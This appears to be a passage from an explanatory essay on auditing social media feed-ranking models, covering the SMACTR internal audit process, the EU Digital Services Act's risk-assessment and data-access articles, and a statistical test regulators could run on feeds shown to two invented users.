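Only the platform can do all of this before launch, since it has the logged pools, both models and access to users. Raji and colleagues designed a process for such internal audits, called SMACTR. Bekavac and Mayer list its five stages as scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. For a new ranking model, the team would decide which harms and users to cover, trace how the system works and who is responsible for it, and gather the logs, weights and earlier test results. It would then run the replay, collect the ratings, and compare the results with the stopping rule. The process depends on the company's cooperation. Auditors who report to the people in charge of the launch may find it hard to stop it, which is another reason to write the rule down first.

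The European Union's Digital Services Act requires part of this work. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public health, at least once a year and before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider the design of their recommender systems in these assessments, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

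The Act doesn't require a replay or define "critical impact". Replacing a whole ranking model, as X did in January 2026, seems to qualify. Changing the weights might not, although X's reported weight changes between August and December were enough to reverse how the joke and the quarrel ranked. The duty concerns systemic risks, so it may not cover a feed that users merely find disappointing.

Regulators can require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender under Article 40(3). They could also test it from outside. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a method for rules of the form "the feed should be similar for these two users". The regulator runs the algorithm for two invented users who differ in one respect, such as their politics, and estimates a property of each feed. If the property is the share of angry posts, the platform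 fails when

(p₁ − p₂)² / [p₁(1 − p₁)] ≥ 3.84 × 2/m

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and m is the number of posts in each feed. The figure 3.84 limits false accusations to about 5 per cent in large samples. With shares of 15 and 24 per cent, the left side is 0.064. The threshold is 0.038 for 200 posts and 0.077 for 100, so the platform would fail the longer test and pass the shorter one. The method can detect a difference between users, but it can't show that everyone is getting too many angry posts.

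Independent researchers can apply for non-public data under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. Bekavac and Mayer observe that the Act doesn't mention source code but nothing in the article excludes it, and that vetted researchers could ask for items missing from X's public code. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One concerned researchers' access to data, but none concerned ranking.

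Researchers have to apply for the data through a national regulator, so they usually won't get it until after a launch. They could still replay the change and check the platform's own assessment of it, as long as the platform had kept the old model and the logged pools.
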